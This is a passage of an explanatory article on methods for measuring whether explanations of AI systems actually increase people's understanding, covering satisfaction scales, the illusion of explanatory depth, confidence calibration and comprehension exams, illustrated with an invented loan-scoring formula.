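# How to measure whether explanations of AI systems increase understanding

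## What it means to understand an AI system from an explanation

Explainable AI is the field of research that tries to make AI systems understandable to the people who use them or are affected by their decisions. It does this through explanations, which give people information about why a system produced a particular output or how it works in general. For example, a bank may tell a customer why its software turned down a loan application, or a hospital may show a radiologist which part of a scan led a program to flag a tumour. These explanations are meant to help people catch errors, contest decisions or judge how far to rely on the system, but they can do so only if people learn something true from them.

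Feeling informed by an explanation is poor evidence of understanding the system. In *Metrics for Explainable AI*, Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2018) asked how anyone would know that an explanation had worked and that the user had reached a practical understanding of the system. In *Information That Matters*, an interview study in Austria, Schmude, Koesten and colleagues (2024) let 24 people question a researcher about either an algorithm that predicts job seekers' chances of employment or a health wristband for older people, and then decide whether the system should be used. Nine became more confident in their decision, but only four said they understood the system better than before, and six said they understood it less well. One participant justified a high rating by mentioning television programmes about AI. Such ratings don't show whether the six had learned less than the others or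 had learned enough to notice what they were missing.

### A refused loan and five ways to explain it

Take an invented lender that scores each application with a short formula:

score = 2 × income (in £10,000s) − 5 × missed payments + years in current job

The lender approves any application that scores 5 or more. Its average applicant earns £40,000, has missed one payment and has spent three years in the same job, so they score 8 − 5 + 3 = 6 and get a loan. Applicant A earns £30,000, has missed two payments and has spent five years in the same job, so they score 6 − 10 + 5 = 1 and the lender refuses them. Real credit models are usually larger and hidden from the applicant, but anyone can check an explanation of a formula this small by hand.

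| Form of explanation | What applicant A might receive |
|---|---|
| Feature contributions | Compared with the average applicant: income −2, missed payments −5, years in job +2 |
| Counterfactual | With one missed payment instead of two, the score would have been 6 and the lender would have approved the loan |
| Similar cases | Someone with the same income, one missed payment and four years in the job scored 5 and got the loan; someone with the same income, two missed payments and six years scored 2 and did not |
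| General description | The model adds points for income and for time in the job, and takes points off for missed payments |
| Written reasons from a language model | The two missed payments were the main reason for the refusal, although steady employment counted in the applicant's favour |

Each feature's contribution is its weight multiplied by A's distance from the average: 2 × (3 − 4) for income, −5 × (2 − 1) for missed payments, and 1 × (5 − 3) for years in the job. The contributions add up to −5, the difference between A's score of 1 and the average score of 6. The methods LIME and SHAP produce numbers of this kind for models too complex to understand by reading their formulas. Both are common subjects of research on understanding, according to *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022), a survey of 97 papers with user studies.

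A counterfactual describes one of several changes that would lead to a different outcome. Applicant A would also reach 5 with £20,000 more income or four more years in the job, and whoever writes the explanation chooses which change A hears about. Readers who are given similar cases have to work out the rule themselves. The general description outlines the rule but doesn't explain why A was refused.

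A language model may write reasons by putting the lender's formula into prose, or it may make the decision itself and then write an account of its own answer. Many papers call the second kind of text a "self-explanation", and software engineers use the related phrase "self-explainable systems" for software that explains its own behaviour. Psychologists used "self-explanation" earlier, for a learner explaining the material to themselves in their own words. Hoffman and colleagues use it in this sense when they list the self-explanation task, also known as "teach-back", among the methods for drawing out what a user believes about a system. The two meanings need separate names, and *self-explanation* is the better name for the reader's activity, with *the model's own explanation* for the language model's text.

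### The explanation, the decision and the model

Applicant A could understand the explanation but little about the system. *In Terms of Explainability* (2026), a paper on writing requirements for self-explainable systems, separates understanding how information is presented from understanding its content. Someone who knows that a minus sign means lost points understands the presentation. The content is harder to understand because each contribution is relative to a comparison applicant. If A is compared with an applicant who earns £20,000 instead of the average applicant, A's income contributes +2 instead of −2, even though the model and the refusal stay the same.

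An applicant can read every number in an explanation correctly and still misunderstand how the lender calculates scores. Applicant A sees −5 beside two missed payments and naturally concludes that each one lowers the score by 2.5 points. A would therefore expect a single missed payment to give a score of 3.5 and another refusal, but the true score would be 6.

Psychologists call such a picture a mental model, meaning a person's own idea of how something works, whether right or wrong. Hoffman and colleagues apply the term to a user's understanding of an AI system. They hypothesize that good explanations improve users' mental models, which in turn lead to well-placed trust and better performance.

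A mental model may cover one decision or the whole system. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, use a rejected loan to illustrate *local* understanding, which means knowing the reasons for a specific decision. *Global* understanding means knowing the patterns the system follows in general. They suggest that a person who wants a justification needs local understanding, and that someone looking for bias or doing science needs global understanding. A person can have one without the other. Applicant A may know exactly why the lender refused the loan and still be surprised that it approves someone with three missed payments, two years in the job and an income of £90,000 (18 − 15 + 2 = 5). A journalist who knows the formula but not A's figures understands how the lender decides in general but can't explain why it refused A.

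People also want to know things that none of the five forms contains. Schmude and colleagues sorted their participants' questions and counted 187 about the system's specifications, such as its inputs, errors and limits. Another 201 were about the data, everyday use or the setting, including who is responsible, what happens to the counsellor's conversation with the job seeker, and why the authorities want the system. Participants asked many of the technical questions only after the researchers gave them a list of sample questions. An explanation can therefore fully convey the formula without answering the reader's own question.

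### Understanding as something a person can do

Nobody can look at a mental model directly. Speith and colleagues get round this by defining understanding through abilities, and *In Terms of Explainability* adopts their account as a formal condition: a person from the target group understands a thing if and only if they have one or more of the abilities that go with understanding it. The abilities fall into six clusters, which look like this at the lender:

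- *Recognising*: seeing that the 1 on the letter is a score and that it means refusal.
- *Assessing*: judging whether the refusal is reasonable, for instance by noticing that one of the missed payments belongs to somebody else.
- *Predicting*: saying what the lender will decide about a new applicant.
- *Intervening*: finding a change that would bring approval or, for a developer, changing the model so that it behaves differently.
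- *Explaining*: giving the causes of the score, or describing how the parts of the formula produce it.
- *Designing*: specifying a scoring model that meets the lender's requirements from scratch.

The list runs roughly from easy to hard, with intervening and explaining about equally hard, but people don't have to acquire the abilities in that order. Someone could recite the whole formula without knowing whether five points is a sensible penalty for a missed payment. Having more of the abilities is also not always better. Applicant A mainly needs to intervene, while an auditor who suspects discrimination has to assess the model's behaviour across many applicants and predict that it will stay within the rules. On this account, we can't say whether A "understood" until someone specifies which ability A needed.

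There are objections to equating understanding with abilities. *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2021) points out that a person can watch a transparent process and replicate it without understanding what underlies it. It cites the Chinese Room, a thought experiment in which a man who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following a rule book. Similarly, a clerk with the lender's formula on a card would predict every decision correctly but might not know what credit risk is. A person may also understand something but lack the words to explain it or the means to act on it, which suggests that abilities result from understanding rather than constitute it.

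These objections matter less for measurement than for philosophy, because a researcher can derive a task from the abilities account but not from a theory of inner states. The clerk example does show that a person can sometimes pass a single task without understanding, so success on one task supports a claim only about the ability it tests.

*Forms of Understanding for XAI-Explanations* (Buschmeier, Buhl and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two kinds of understanding. *Comprehension* is knowing that something is the case and being able to put it into words. *Enabledness* is knowing how to do or decide something. Each ranges from shallow to deep, and a person can have one without the other. Native English speakers choose correctly between "I work" and "I am working", but most could not state the rule. Someone may know all about spinning wheels, fibres and twist and still be unable to spin a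 usable thread. A person with a good deal of both has what Buschmeier and colleagues call *agency*, the capacity to control a situation and adapt it to their own goals.

Buschmeier and colleagues work through their own example of a bank loan. A client who knows nothing about lending enters some details on a website, is refused, and asks why the answer was not different. The client gathers from the replies that small changes to several inputs may achieve more than a large change to one. (At the invented lender, £10,000 more income and two more years in the job would take A from 1 to 5.) By trying further changes, the client learns to predict the decision and can then choose which loan to apply for. This is a thought experiment, and Buschmeier and colleagues acknowledge that it is generous, because the client must already know how to read a counterfactual and how to use a series of them systematically.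 Many real applicants would not know how to do this.

Philosophers disagree about where to draw the line between knowing that and knowing how. Sullivan (2018) argues that the abilities involved in understanding why something happened, such as drawing conclusions and answering questions, are the same cognitive abilities that ordinary factual knowledge involves, and are not practical skills. Buschmeier and colleagues concede that comprehension can be observed only when a person does something with it. The distinction between comprehension and enabledness is still useful in a study because the two need different tests. Asking A how a missed payment affects the application tests comprehension, while asking A to find the easiest way to get the loan tests enabledness, and A may well pass one test and fail the other.

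### Whether the explanation is true

Everything so far assumes that the explanation describes the model correctly. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what drove the AI system's output; some papers call it correctness or fidelity. Suppose the lender's letter attributes the refusal to low income alone. The letter is plausible and easy to follow, so Applicant A would pass any quiz on its contents, earn another £10,000, apply again expecting a loan, and score 3. Understanding the letter well would make A more confident in a false belief about the lender.

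*Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021), a survey of ways to explain language-processing models after training, accordingly requires an explanation to be useful to people and to reflect the model accurately. Simple arithmetic is enough to check the accuracy of A's feature contributions. A large neural network has no short formula to check against, and the survey describes measuring the faithfulness of contributions from input features as very challenging. One common strategy is to run the explanation method on a model simple enough to read, such as a logistic regression, and compare the results. Failure counts against the method, but success shows only that it works on simple models, while the method is needed for complex ones. Written reasons from a language model need the same scrutiny, since text can be fluent and sensible whatever produced the answer.

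An explanation can be perfectly faithful to a model and still teach the reader nothing. A printout of a model with ten thousand terms leaves nothing out, but it would be useless to the reader. Understanding requires separate evidence because it happens in the reader, while faithfulness is a relation between the explanation and the model.

### With experts, with lay people, or with nobody

Researchers have three broad ways to evaluate an explanation, and most of the literature uses the names that Doshi-Velez and Kim gave them.

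*Application-grounded* evaluation tests an explanation with its intended users on the task it is meant to support. For example, loan officers might review real refusals with and without feature contributions, while the researcher counts how many wrongful refusals they find. Doshi-Velez and Kim add a demanding baseline, which is how much explanations written by humans help other humans with the same task. This design takes experts' time, and a result about loan officers may not apply to nurses.

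*Human-grounded* evaluation still uses people but simplifies the task. Lay participants might see A's explanation and then predict the lender's decision on a new applicant (forward simulation), or say what A would have to change to get the loan. Participants are cheaper and easier to find, and the researcher can control how complicated the task is. However, someone who predicts made-up loan decisions well without time pressure may do worse on the job with customers waiting.

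*Functionally-grounded* evaluation involves no people. The researcher computes a formal property that is assumed to indicate quality, such as how few features an explanation mentions. The survey of language-processing models uses the term only for checks on how well an explanation reflects the model. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider the approach most appropriate once experiments with people have validated the kind of model being evaluated, and acceptable when a method is still immature or when an experiment on people would be unethical. They say it is an open problem which computed properties predict success in which real applications. Until that is known for a given application, a good score provides little evidence about whether A would learn anything.

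Studies with people are a small part of the field, though estimates of their share vary. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) worked with a professional librarian to collect 18,254 papers containing keywords about explainability and interpretability, and they reported their finding in the title, *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*. Their employer, MIT Lincoln Laboratory, notes that three earlier counts had examined at most 300 papers. But 1% of the 18,254 papers is about 180, and Pičulin, Petek and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, analysed 607 explainable-AI papers that feature user studies. The keyword search must have missed some, or the two teams used different criteria for which papers to count. Rong and colleagues cite a share of about 20%, but only among projects that evaluate an explanation method.

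Medicine appears to do better at having people validate explanations. According to *Explainable AI in Cancer Imaging Faces Validation Gap*, a trade-press report, experts or users validated the explanations in 104 of 371 publications on cancer imaging. But many of those validations were plausibility checks, in which a medical user judges whether the explanation looks sensible. A radiologist can approve an explanation this way without learning anything about the program that produced it.

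## Asking users whether they understand

The easiest way to learn whether an explanation worked is to ask the people who read it, and researchers usually do this with rating scales. Participants rate their agreement with a statement such as "I understand how the lender reached its decision," often from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 or 7 (strongly agree). The researcher then compares the average ratings of groups who saw different explanations.

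### What a satisfaction scale measures

Hoffman and colleagues built the Explanation Satisfaction Scale for people who have already worked with an AI system and received explanations from it. They define satisfaction as the degree to which users feel that they understand the system or process. Their draft had nine statements, and most of them are about something other than understanding:

| What the user judges | Draft statements, in paraphrase |
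|---|---|
| Own understanding | I understand this explanation of how the system works |
| Overall feeling | The explanation is satisfying |
| Content | It has enough detail; it contains irrelevant details; it seems complete |
| Usefulness | It tells me how to use the system; it is useful for my goals |
| Trust | It says how accurate the system is; it lets me judge when to trust the system |

Suppose applicant A, whom the invented lender turned down, rates the lender's letter on a five-point version without the statement about irrelevant details. A gives 2 for understanding and 4 for each of the other seven statements. The average is (2 + 28) / 8 = 3.75, so A counts as fairly satisfied despite reporting that they did not understand.

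Perceived understanding is narrower than satisfaction. In *Explainability in Focus*, the report of a 2025 seminar on evaluating explanations, Stumpf, Teso and Daly define it as the extent to which users believe they understand the model, its outputs and the explanations. One of their sample statements is "I can predict how the model will behave." They note that researchers have proposed scales for satisfaction and trust but have done much less work on scales for perceived understanding.

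Small changes in wording can change what users think they are being asked. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* points out that a person who asks "How does this work?" about a Bluetooth speaker usually wants to know how to connect a phone, not how radio waves work. Similarly, Applicant A might agree with "I understand how the lender's system works" because A knows how to fill in the form. A statement about how the system combines income and missed payments is less likely to be read that way.

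### How far the validation goes

Hoffman and colleagues first asked 35 people at a meeting of explainable-AI researchers whether each statement was essential, useful or unnecessary for measuring satisfaction. Many found the statement about irrelevant details confusing, so Hoffman and colleagues recalculated the results without it. More than half of the participants called each of the other statements essential or useful. On an index of agreement from −1 to +1, computer scientists averaged 0.60, but people with doctorates and self-described researchers averaged 0.43, below the critical value of 0.50 that Hoffman and colleagues cite. Hoffman and colleagues accepted this as reasonably high agreement.

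They also report a Cronbach's alpha of 0.86. This statistic approaches 1 when people who give a high answer to one statement tend to give high answers to the others. A high value means the statements measure something in common, but that could be understanding or a general liking for the explanation.

The remaining check was whether the scale separates good explanations from bad ones. Eight students and junior researchers rated explanations of cruise control, hurricane forecasting and how phones find directions. Experts wrote the good versions, and the study team wrote bad ones that were sparse and contained irrelevant details and some errors. The good versions averaged 42.75 and the bad ones 30.00. The gap is large, but with so few raters it missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p < .08 rather than p < .05).

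The evidence from Hoffman and colleagues suggests that experts find the statements relevant and that users probably give lower scores to plainly poor explanations. Their conclusion that the scale is valid goes further than this. The comparison did not test what the eight raters had learned about cruise control or hurricanes. It also provides little evidence about how users would score a fluent, detailed but false explanation, which is harder to spot.

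### The illusion of explanatory depth

Any scale of perceived understanding relies on people's ability to judge their own knowledge. In 2002 Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil, psychologists at Yale, published experiments in which people did this badly. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes the basic procedure:

1. Participants learned to use a seven-point scale from examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding.
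2. They rated how well they understood the workings of 48 items, such as a zip and a can opener.
3. They wrote a step-by-step explanation of four of the items, with a causal chain linking the steps.
4. They answered a question that required knowledge of the mechanism, and then read an expert's explanation.
5. They rated their understanding again on the same scale.

According to Project Syndicate's *Is Ignorance Bliss?*, people rated their understanding on a scale from 1, for little more than a vague image, to 7, for a perfectly detailed mental blueprint. Across several variations of the procedure, they gave higher ratings before they wrote the explanations than afterwards. Rozenblit and Keil named this overestimate the *illusion of explanatory depth*.

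People overestimated their understanding of mechanisms such as crossbows, sewing machines and tides more than their knowledge of facts (the capitals of countries), procedures (cooking pasta) or stories (the plots of films). General boastfulness would not produce this pattern. *Knowing the limits of one's understanding* (Mills and Keil, 2004) also describes adults as much more accurate about facts, procedures and stories. People usually know whether they can name a capital, because they either produce the name or fail to, but it is harder to say what a complete explanation of a sewing machine would contain.

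Another cause Rozenblit and Keil suggested is that people who can name the visible parts of a device tend to assume they know how the parts work together. Feature contributions give a reader this kind of knowledge. Applicant A can list income, missed payments and years in the job, and may mistake the list for an understanding of the formula. Learners also seem particularly prone to overestimate their understanding when someone explains something to them, according to *Misconceptions in Physics Explainer Videos and the Illusion of Understanding*.

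Expertise doesn't reliably prevent people from overestimating their understanding. In *The Curse of Expertise*, better-educated people judged their grasp of familiar topics accurately but overestimated how well they could explain topics from their own college major. A study that uses specialists instead of lay participants therefore still has to test their understanding.

Keil (2003), in *Folkscience*, argues that people still have skeletal frameworks of expectations and can draw on what others know. That is plenty for someone who just wants to open a tin. *Broad effects of shallow understanding* reports that explaining an unrelated phenomenon also exposes the illusion. When people try to explain a zip and get stuck, part of the drop may therefore reflect a general loss of confidence rather than the discovery of what they don't know about zips. This makes the size of the drop a poor measure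 of how much someone was missing about a particular device.

### The same test with AI explanations

*I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (Chromik, Eiband and colleagues, 2021) adapted the procedure to an AI system that comes with explanations. Participants played private lenders on a fictional crowd-lending platform. A working machine-learning model predicted each borrower's risk of default from seven features, including credit history and number of dependents. The screen showed a table of 16 loan requests at a time. Red shading marked features that raised the predicted risk from a base value of 32%, and blue marked features that lowered it. For one borrower, having three or more dependents lowered the predicted risk by 7 percentage points. The study used SHAP to calculate these contributions. Participants could also sort the table, call up other requests and enter borrowers of their own.

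Forty people from a university mailing list took part by video call with a moderator, and 107 online workers did the study alone. The online group first spent about five minutes looking at predictions without explanations. Both groups then explored the explanations for up to ten minutes, wrote 50 to 100 words on how the model behaved, answered eight prediction questions, and saw their results. Participants rated their understanding after every stage on a seven-point scale, where 1 meant being able to name the features, 4 meant understanding their relative importance, and 7 meant understanding the effect of individual values and how features interact.

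| Average rating after each stage | With a moderator (40) | Online (107) |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions without explanations | – | 4.33 |
| Predictions with explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| Writing down how the model behaves | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| Answering the prediction questions | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| Seeing their own results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

After seeing their results, 63% of the moderated group and 72% of the online group lowered the rating they had given after exploring the explanations by at least one point. The average rating fell by 0.87 points in the moderated group and 1.11 points online. People had some reason to lower their ratings, since they answered an average of only 2.85 of the eight questions correctly with a moderator and 2.66 online, compared with about 1.9 for guessing. In six of the questions, they placed a borrower's predicted risk in one of five bands, and in the other two they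 picked the riskiest or safest of three borrowers.

The illusion of understanding began before participants saw any explanations. Online participants rated their understanding at 4.33 after a few minutes of looking at predictions alone, and their ratings rose by only 0.42 once they had explanations. Even that rise is hard to attribute to the explanations alone, because participants also got more time with the data and a tool for trying out different borrowers.

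The ratings fell for different reasons in the two groups. Writing an explanation lowered the moderated group's ratings, as it had in the psychology experiments, but made no significant difference online. Moderated participants spent 10.9 minutes writing, and online participants spent 6.7. Chromik and colleagues think the online group relied on quick impressions and noticed the gaps only when they saw their scores. This is plausible, but the groups also differed in how they were recruited and whether someone was watching. Answering the questions did not lower the average rating in either group, so a test probably won't correct people's ratings if they give them before seeing their results.

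Chromik and colleagues did not test participants before showing them the explanations, so the scores can't show how much participants learned from them. The rating scale and the test also cover different things. A participant who knew that credit history mattered most would deserve a 4 but might still put several borrowers in the wrong band. The clearest evidence that participants overestimated their understanding is that they later lowered their own ratings.

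Six participants thought aloud in moderated sessions, and their remarks suggest how the misunderstandings arose. One decided early that credit history determined the prediction, then came across a borrower who didn't fit that rule. Others remembered a striking detail, such as self-employed people in rural areas being high risk, but missed that another feature, such as gender, also affected the prediction. The participants could follow individual explanations but struggled to tell which were typical of the model.

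### Scoring confidence against answers

A rating of 4.75 out of 7 and a test score of 2.66 out of 8 are in different units, so subtracting one from the other is meaningless. Researchers can avoid this problem by asking people how confident they are in each test answer. *Calibration*, the agreement between perceived and demonstrated understanding, is easiest to calculate when people give their confidence as a percentage.

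Suppose A reads the lender's letter and predicts the lender's decisions on five new applicants. Each guess has a 50% chance of being right, so A gives a confidence between 50% and 100%.

| New applicant | True decision | A's prediction | Confidence | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £60,000, 1 missed payment, 2 years in job | Approve (9) | Approve | 80% | Yes |
| £20,000, 2 missed payments, 3 years | Refuse (−3) | Refuse | 100% | Yes |
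| £30,000, 1 missed payment, 5 years | Approve (6) | Refuse | 90% | No |
| £90,000, 3 missed payments, 2 years | Approve (5) | Refuse | 90% | No |
| £40,000, none missed, 1 year | Approve (9) | Approve | 60% | Yes |

A's average confidence is 420 / 5 = 84%, and A got three of five right, or 60%. The difference of 24 percentage points is A's overconfidence. A negative difference would mean underconfidence.

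The average doesn't show whether people are more confident when they are right. Someone who makes the same five predictions with 60% confidence each time has a difference of zero, but is equally confident in the right and wrong answers. It therefore helps to compare confidence in right and wrong answers as well. A averages 80% when right and 90% when wrong, so A is more confident in the cases where the letter misled them.

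The *Brier score*, which forecasters use, combines both aspects in one number:

Brier score = average of (confidence − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and lower scores are better. A's score is (0.04 + 0 + 0.81 + 0.81 + 0.16) / 5 = 0.364. The person who always says 60% gets 0.24. A would have scored better by admitting to guessing every time, which gets 0.25.

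Five questions are too few to judge anyone's understanding firmly, since one answer changes the accuracy by 20 percentage points. Stumpf and colleagues recommend analysing performance on individual questions rather than adding up the correct answers, because questions differ in difficulty. In this example, both wrong answers concern people with missed payments, which suggests a specific misconception that a better letter could correct.

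Chromik and colleagues asked participants to rate their confidence on a five-point scale from "very unconfident" to "very confident". Converting these ratings into percentages would take guesswork, but they can be used to compare groups. The online participants were more confident on average than the moderated ones, and their predictions were less accurate.

Researchers should be careful about calling the lowest scorers overconfident, because some of them know more than their scores suggest. Luck affects every short test, and people at the bottom have had more than their share of bad luck. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* attributes part of the Dunning-Kruger effect, the tendency of non-experts to overestimate their abilities, to this phenomenon, known as regression to the mean, but notes that the size of its contribution is disputed.

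### What ratings are good for

Ratings are easy to collect. A participant can rate eight statements in a minute or two, and researchers can use the same statements for a credit model or a medical scanner, whereas a test needs new questions and correct answers for each system. Most of the extra work of a test is in writing it, since participants don't need much longer to answer it. Chromik and colleagues' online participants took an average of only 3.3 minutes to answer the eight prediction questions.

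Advocates of ratings also expect them to predict whether people will use a system. Chromik (2021) argues in his dissertation, *Human-centric Explanation Facilities*, that leaving sceptical users' questions unanswered affects their trust, their decisions and eventually whether they adopt the system. Stumpf and colleagues warn that over- or underconfidence could lead people to use a system too much or too little. Both claims are reasonable, but neither comes with data comparing ratings with later use. A company could collect such data by recording new users' ratings and checking who still uses the product three months later. Even if the ratings strongly predicted use, they would not be evidence of learning, because A could confidently misread the lender's letter and apply again straight away.

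The best argument for ratings is that perceived understanding matters in itself, and tests of comprehension cannot measure it. Hoffman and colleagues' list of what people want from explanations includes several feelings, such as satisfaction at having understood a decision or relief of curiosity. An applicant who feels lost may not contest a wrongful refusal, even if they could pass a test on the reasons for it.

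If applicants rate one letter above another, the lender can conclude that they feel better informed by it or like it more, depending on the statements they rated. Low ratings are a warning that readers feel lost, and a few interviews may reveal why. High ratings can't establish that anyone has learned how the lender decides, partly because people may be satisfied by explanations without content. To establish that, the lender needs to use a test alongside the ratings, as Baer and colleagues did in 2026 when they compared ratings with predictions.

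A rise in ratings is not always desirable. In Chromik and colleagues' study, most participants lowered their ratings, and 85% of the moderated participants and 69% of the online ones then agreed that the procedure had helped them assess their own understanding of the AI.

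## Examination questions

The lender can test what applicants have learned by asking examination questions with known answers, such as which feature lowered the score most. A badly chosen question can give credit to applicants who learned nothing, or fail to detect a false belief that most applicants share.

### Choosing the questions

An exam should start from what the user needs to know. Stumpf and colleagues suggest finding this out with goal-directed task analysis, which works back from people's goals to the information they need. Applicant A's goal is to get a loan, and after the refusal A has to decide whether to dispute it, try elsewhere, or wait and apply again. A needs to know which figures the lender used in order to dispute the refusal, and what change would be enough in order to apply again. A doesn't need to know why the lender set the penalty for a missed payment at five points.

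The right depth also depends on the user. Stumpf and colleagues compare a driver, who knows how to operate a car, with a mechanic, who knows how its parts work and can repair them. A is in the driver's position, while the lender's engineers need to know what the mechanic knows, so one exam would not suit both.

Sanneman and Shah's three levels of explanation are a useful source of questions. They adapted the levels from Endsley's work on situation awareness, which is how well people perceive, understand and anticipate what is happening around them:

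- *Perception*: what the AI system did or decided.
- *Comprehension*: why it did so, and what this means in terms of its goals.
- *Projection*: what it will do next, what it would do in a similar case, or what would have to change for a different outcome.

Rong and colleagues list some standard types of question from earlier user studies. In a feature importance query, people say which features the model uses. In a marginal effects query, they say whether raising one feature would raise the prediction. These questions are useful when a model is too complicated for people to work out its whole output.

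Suppose the lender wants to compare three versions of A's letter. Every version states that A scored 1 and that the lender approves scores of 5 or more. One version adds the feature contributions (income −2, missed payments −5, years in job +2, compared with the average applicant). Another adds the counterfactual about having one missed payment instead of two. The last adds the general description, that the model adds points for income and time in the job and takes points off for missed payments. A short exam might look like this, with "cannot tell from this letter" as an option for every question:

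| Question | Level | Answer from contributions | Answer from counterfactual | Answer from general description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How many points short of approval was A? | Perception | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Which feature lowered A's score most, compared with the average applicant? | Comprehension | Missed payments | Cannot tell | Cannot tell |
| If A earned more and nothing else changed, would the score rise or fall? | Projection | Cannot tell | Cannot tell | Rise |
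| Would one fewer missed payment have been enough? | Projection | Cannot tell | Yes | Cannot tell |
| Would the lender approve another applicant who has one missed payment? | Projection | Cannot tell | Cannot tell | Cannot tell |

"Cannot tell" is the right answer to an out-of-scope question, which is one that the explanation doesn't give enough information to answer. The examiner can check that a question is out of scope by finding two systems that would produce the same explanation but different answers. For example, the question about one fewer missed payment is out of scope for the contributions letter, which gives −5 for missed payments but not how many payments the average applicant has missed. At this lender that number is one, and one fewer missed payment would bring A to 6. If it were zero and each missed payment took off 2.5 points, the letter would show the same −5, but A would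 reach only 3.5.

This also means a small addition to the letter can change the right answer. If the contributions letter said that the average applicant has missed one payment, and that the lender adds up separate points for each feature, a careful reader could work out the 6. The examiner therefore needs the letter's exact wording when writing the answers.

A researcher also has to decide whether the exam tests understanding of the letter or of the lender. Suppose someone reads only the contributions and answers that one fewer missed payment would have been enough. The answer is correct about the lender, but the contributions don't justify it. The researcher should therefore mark it correct if the exam is about the lender and wrong if it is about the letter. Rong and colleagues likewise separate studies of whether people understand a model from studies of whether they understand the explanation.

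### Piloting and marking

Trying the questions on a few people first can reveal confusing wording and questions that are much too easy or too hard. Xuan, Small and colleagues (2023), in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, piloted their exam on 12 researchers over two rounds and on 15 online workers over two more rounds. They used the feedback to adjust the difficulty and to judge how many questions people could answer before they got tired. They also dropped a general health check, which they had planned as a lower-stakes comparison to a high-stakes medical scenario, because most of the researchers thought both were high-stakes.

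It also helps to give the questions to people who have not seen any explanation. If 80 out of 100 of them correctly guess that missed payments lowered A's score most, the letter can add few correct answers. A case where common sense misleads would work better. An applicant who earns £10,000, has missed one payment and has spent three years in the job scores 2 − 5 + 3 = 0, which is 6 points below average. Income accounts for all 6 points, because this applicant matches the average on the other two features, but many people would probably blame the missed payment.

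The lender's exam shows why Stumpf and colleagues advise analysing questions individually. A reader of the contributions letter who ticks "cannot tell" for all five questions gets three right. Another reader answers the first two correctly but gets the rest wrong by assuming that the contributions settle them. A reader who may have learned nothing therefore scores higher than one who read the numbers correctly. Researchers should at least report separate scores for in-scope and out-of-scope questions.

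Scores on multiple-choice questions also include lucky guesses. Suppose a person knows the answers to a share *p* of the questions and guesses blindly among *k* options on the rest. Their expected score is *p* + (1 − *p*)/*k*, and solving for *p* gives the usual correction for guessing:

corrected score = (score − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k)

With four options, a score of 70% becomes (0.70 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 60%, and with two options it becomes 40%. The correction is most useful for comparing exams with different numbers of options. If every question has the same number of options, it doesn't change which of two groups did better on the same questions.

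The formula assumes that people either know an answer or guess at random, but many will rule out an option or two, and some will choose a wrong answer because they believe it. A group that scores 10% on four-option questions gets a corrected score of −20%. Random guessing would give a corrected score of about zero, so a clearly negative score suggests that many of the readers share a misconception.

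Researchers often include questions to screen out inattentive participants, and they should keep these separate from the questions that measure understanding. In one of Xuan and colleagues' attention checks, participants picked which of four pieces of information a patient had given to the model, with the answer on the same page. Xuan and colleagues excluded anyone who failed at least two of the three checks, which removed one of 201 people, and did not count the checks towards the exam score.

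Excluding people because they failed a question about the explanation would distort the results. Suppose 80 of 100 people who read one letter can name the feature that lowered A's score most, but only 40 of 100 who read another letter can. If the researcher drops everyone who got this wrong, the remaining 40 may do as well on the other questions as the remaining 80, and the worse letter will look as good as the better one. It is safer to screen people with questions about the instructions, as long as they answer before the researcher assigns the letters.

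### From early quizzes to ELIA

Researchers have tested people on explanations of AI systems since at least 2009, when Lim, Dey and Avrahami published *Why and Why Not Explanations Improve the Intelligibility of Context-Aware Intelligent Systems*. They compared explanations that answered "why", "why not", "how to" and "what if" questions about a decision tree, a model that reaches its prediction through a series of simple tests. According to Xuan and colleagues, the "why" explanations led to the best understanding. In *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?* (2013), Kulesza and colleagues varied the accuracy and completeness of explanations of a music recommender, and found that completeness helped users' mental models more than accuracy did.

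In *Explaining Decision-Making Algorithms through UI* (2019), Cheng and colleagues tested people's understanding of a university admissions algorithm. Participants had to work out how applicants' features affected the output and predict what would happen if a feature changed. Xuan and colleagues report that scores rose both when people could interact with the explanation and when it exposed the algorithm's inner workings. But exposing the inner workings did not make people feel they understood the algorithm better, so ratings alone would have missed what they learned. Xuan and colleagues also note that the test covered only information contained in the explanations, so it could not show whether people had inferred anything the explanations did not say.

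A recent quiz was too short and too easy to show much about what its participants had learned. In *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA*, Eidt and Feldhus (2026) tested ELIA, a web application that displays the inner workings of a language model. One page shows which words of the prompt influenced the output, another shows which kind of task the model's internal state resembles, and another traces how information passes through the model's layers. A second AI model explains each chart in plain language. Eighteen computer science undergraduates, mostly with little or moderate experience of language models, used the application and answered three multiple-choice questions about each page.

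Novices answered 95% of the questions correctly, intermediate users 98% and experts 100%. Experience did not correlate significantly with score (ρ = 0.30, p = 0.23), and Eidt and Feldhus conclude that the application made comprehension easier for less experienced users.

The exam can't support this conclusion. Novices missed about half a question out of nine on average, which left the experts almost no room to do better. With only 18 people, a correlation would have to reach about 0.47 to be statistically significant, so the study could easily miss a moderate advantage for experienced users. Eidt and Feldhus don't report testing the students beforehand or giving anyone the charts without the written accounts, so readers can't tell how much the AI-written text contributed. The students also frequently relied on the facilitator for context, which may have raised their scores.

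The students' ratings are another sign that the questions were too easy. They gave the chart of influential words a median of only 3 out of 5 for ease of use. Yet even if novices had made all their mistakes on the page with that chart, they would still have averaged about 85% on it. A more informative exam would include harder questions that some students get wrong.

### Reading too much into an explanation

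A person can read everything in an explanation correctly and still draw conclusions that it doesn't support. Xuan and colleagues tested for this in 2023 with 200 online participants in the UK. They showed participants explanations from a home health system that predicts whether someone has a high or low risk of a chronic disease from measurements such as glucose and body mass index (BMI). The system used either a decision tree or logistic regression, a formula that weights and adds up the features. Xuan and colleagues chose these simple models so that the explanations would be completely faithful and any mistakes would come from the readers or the presentation.

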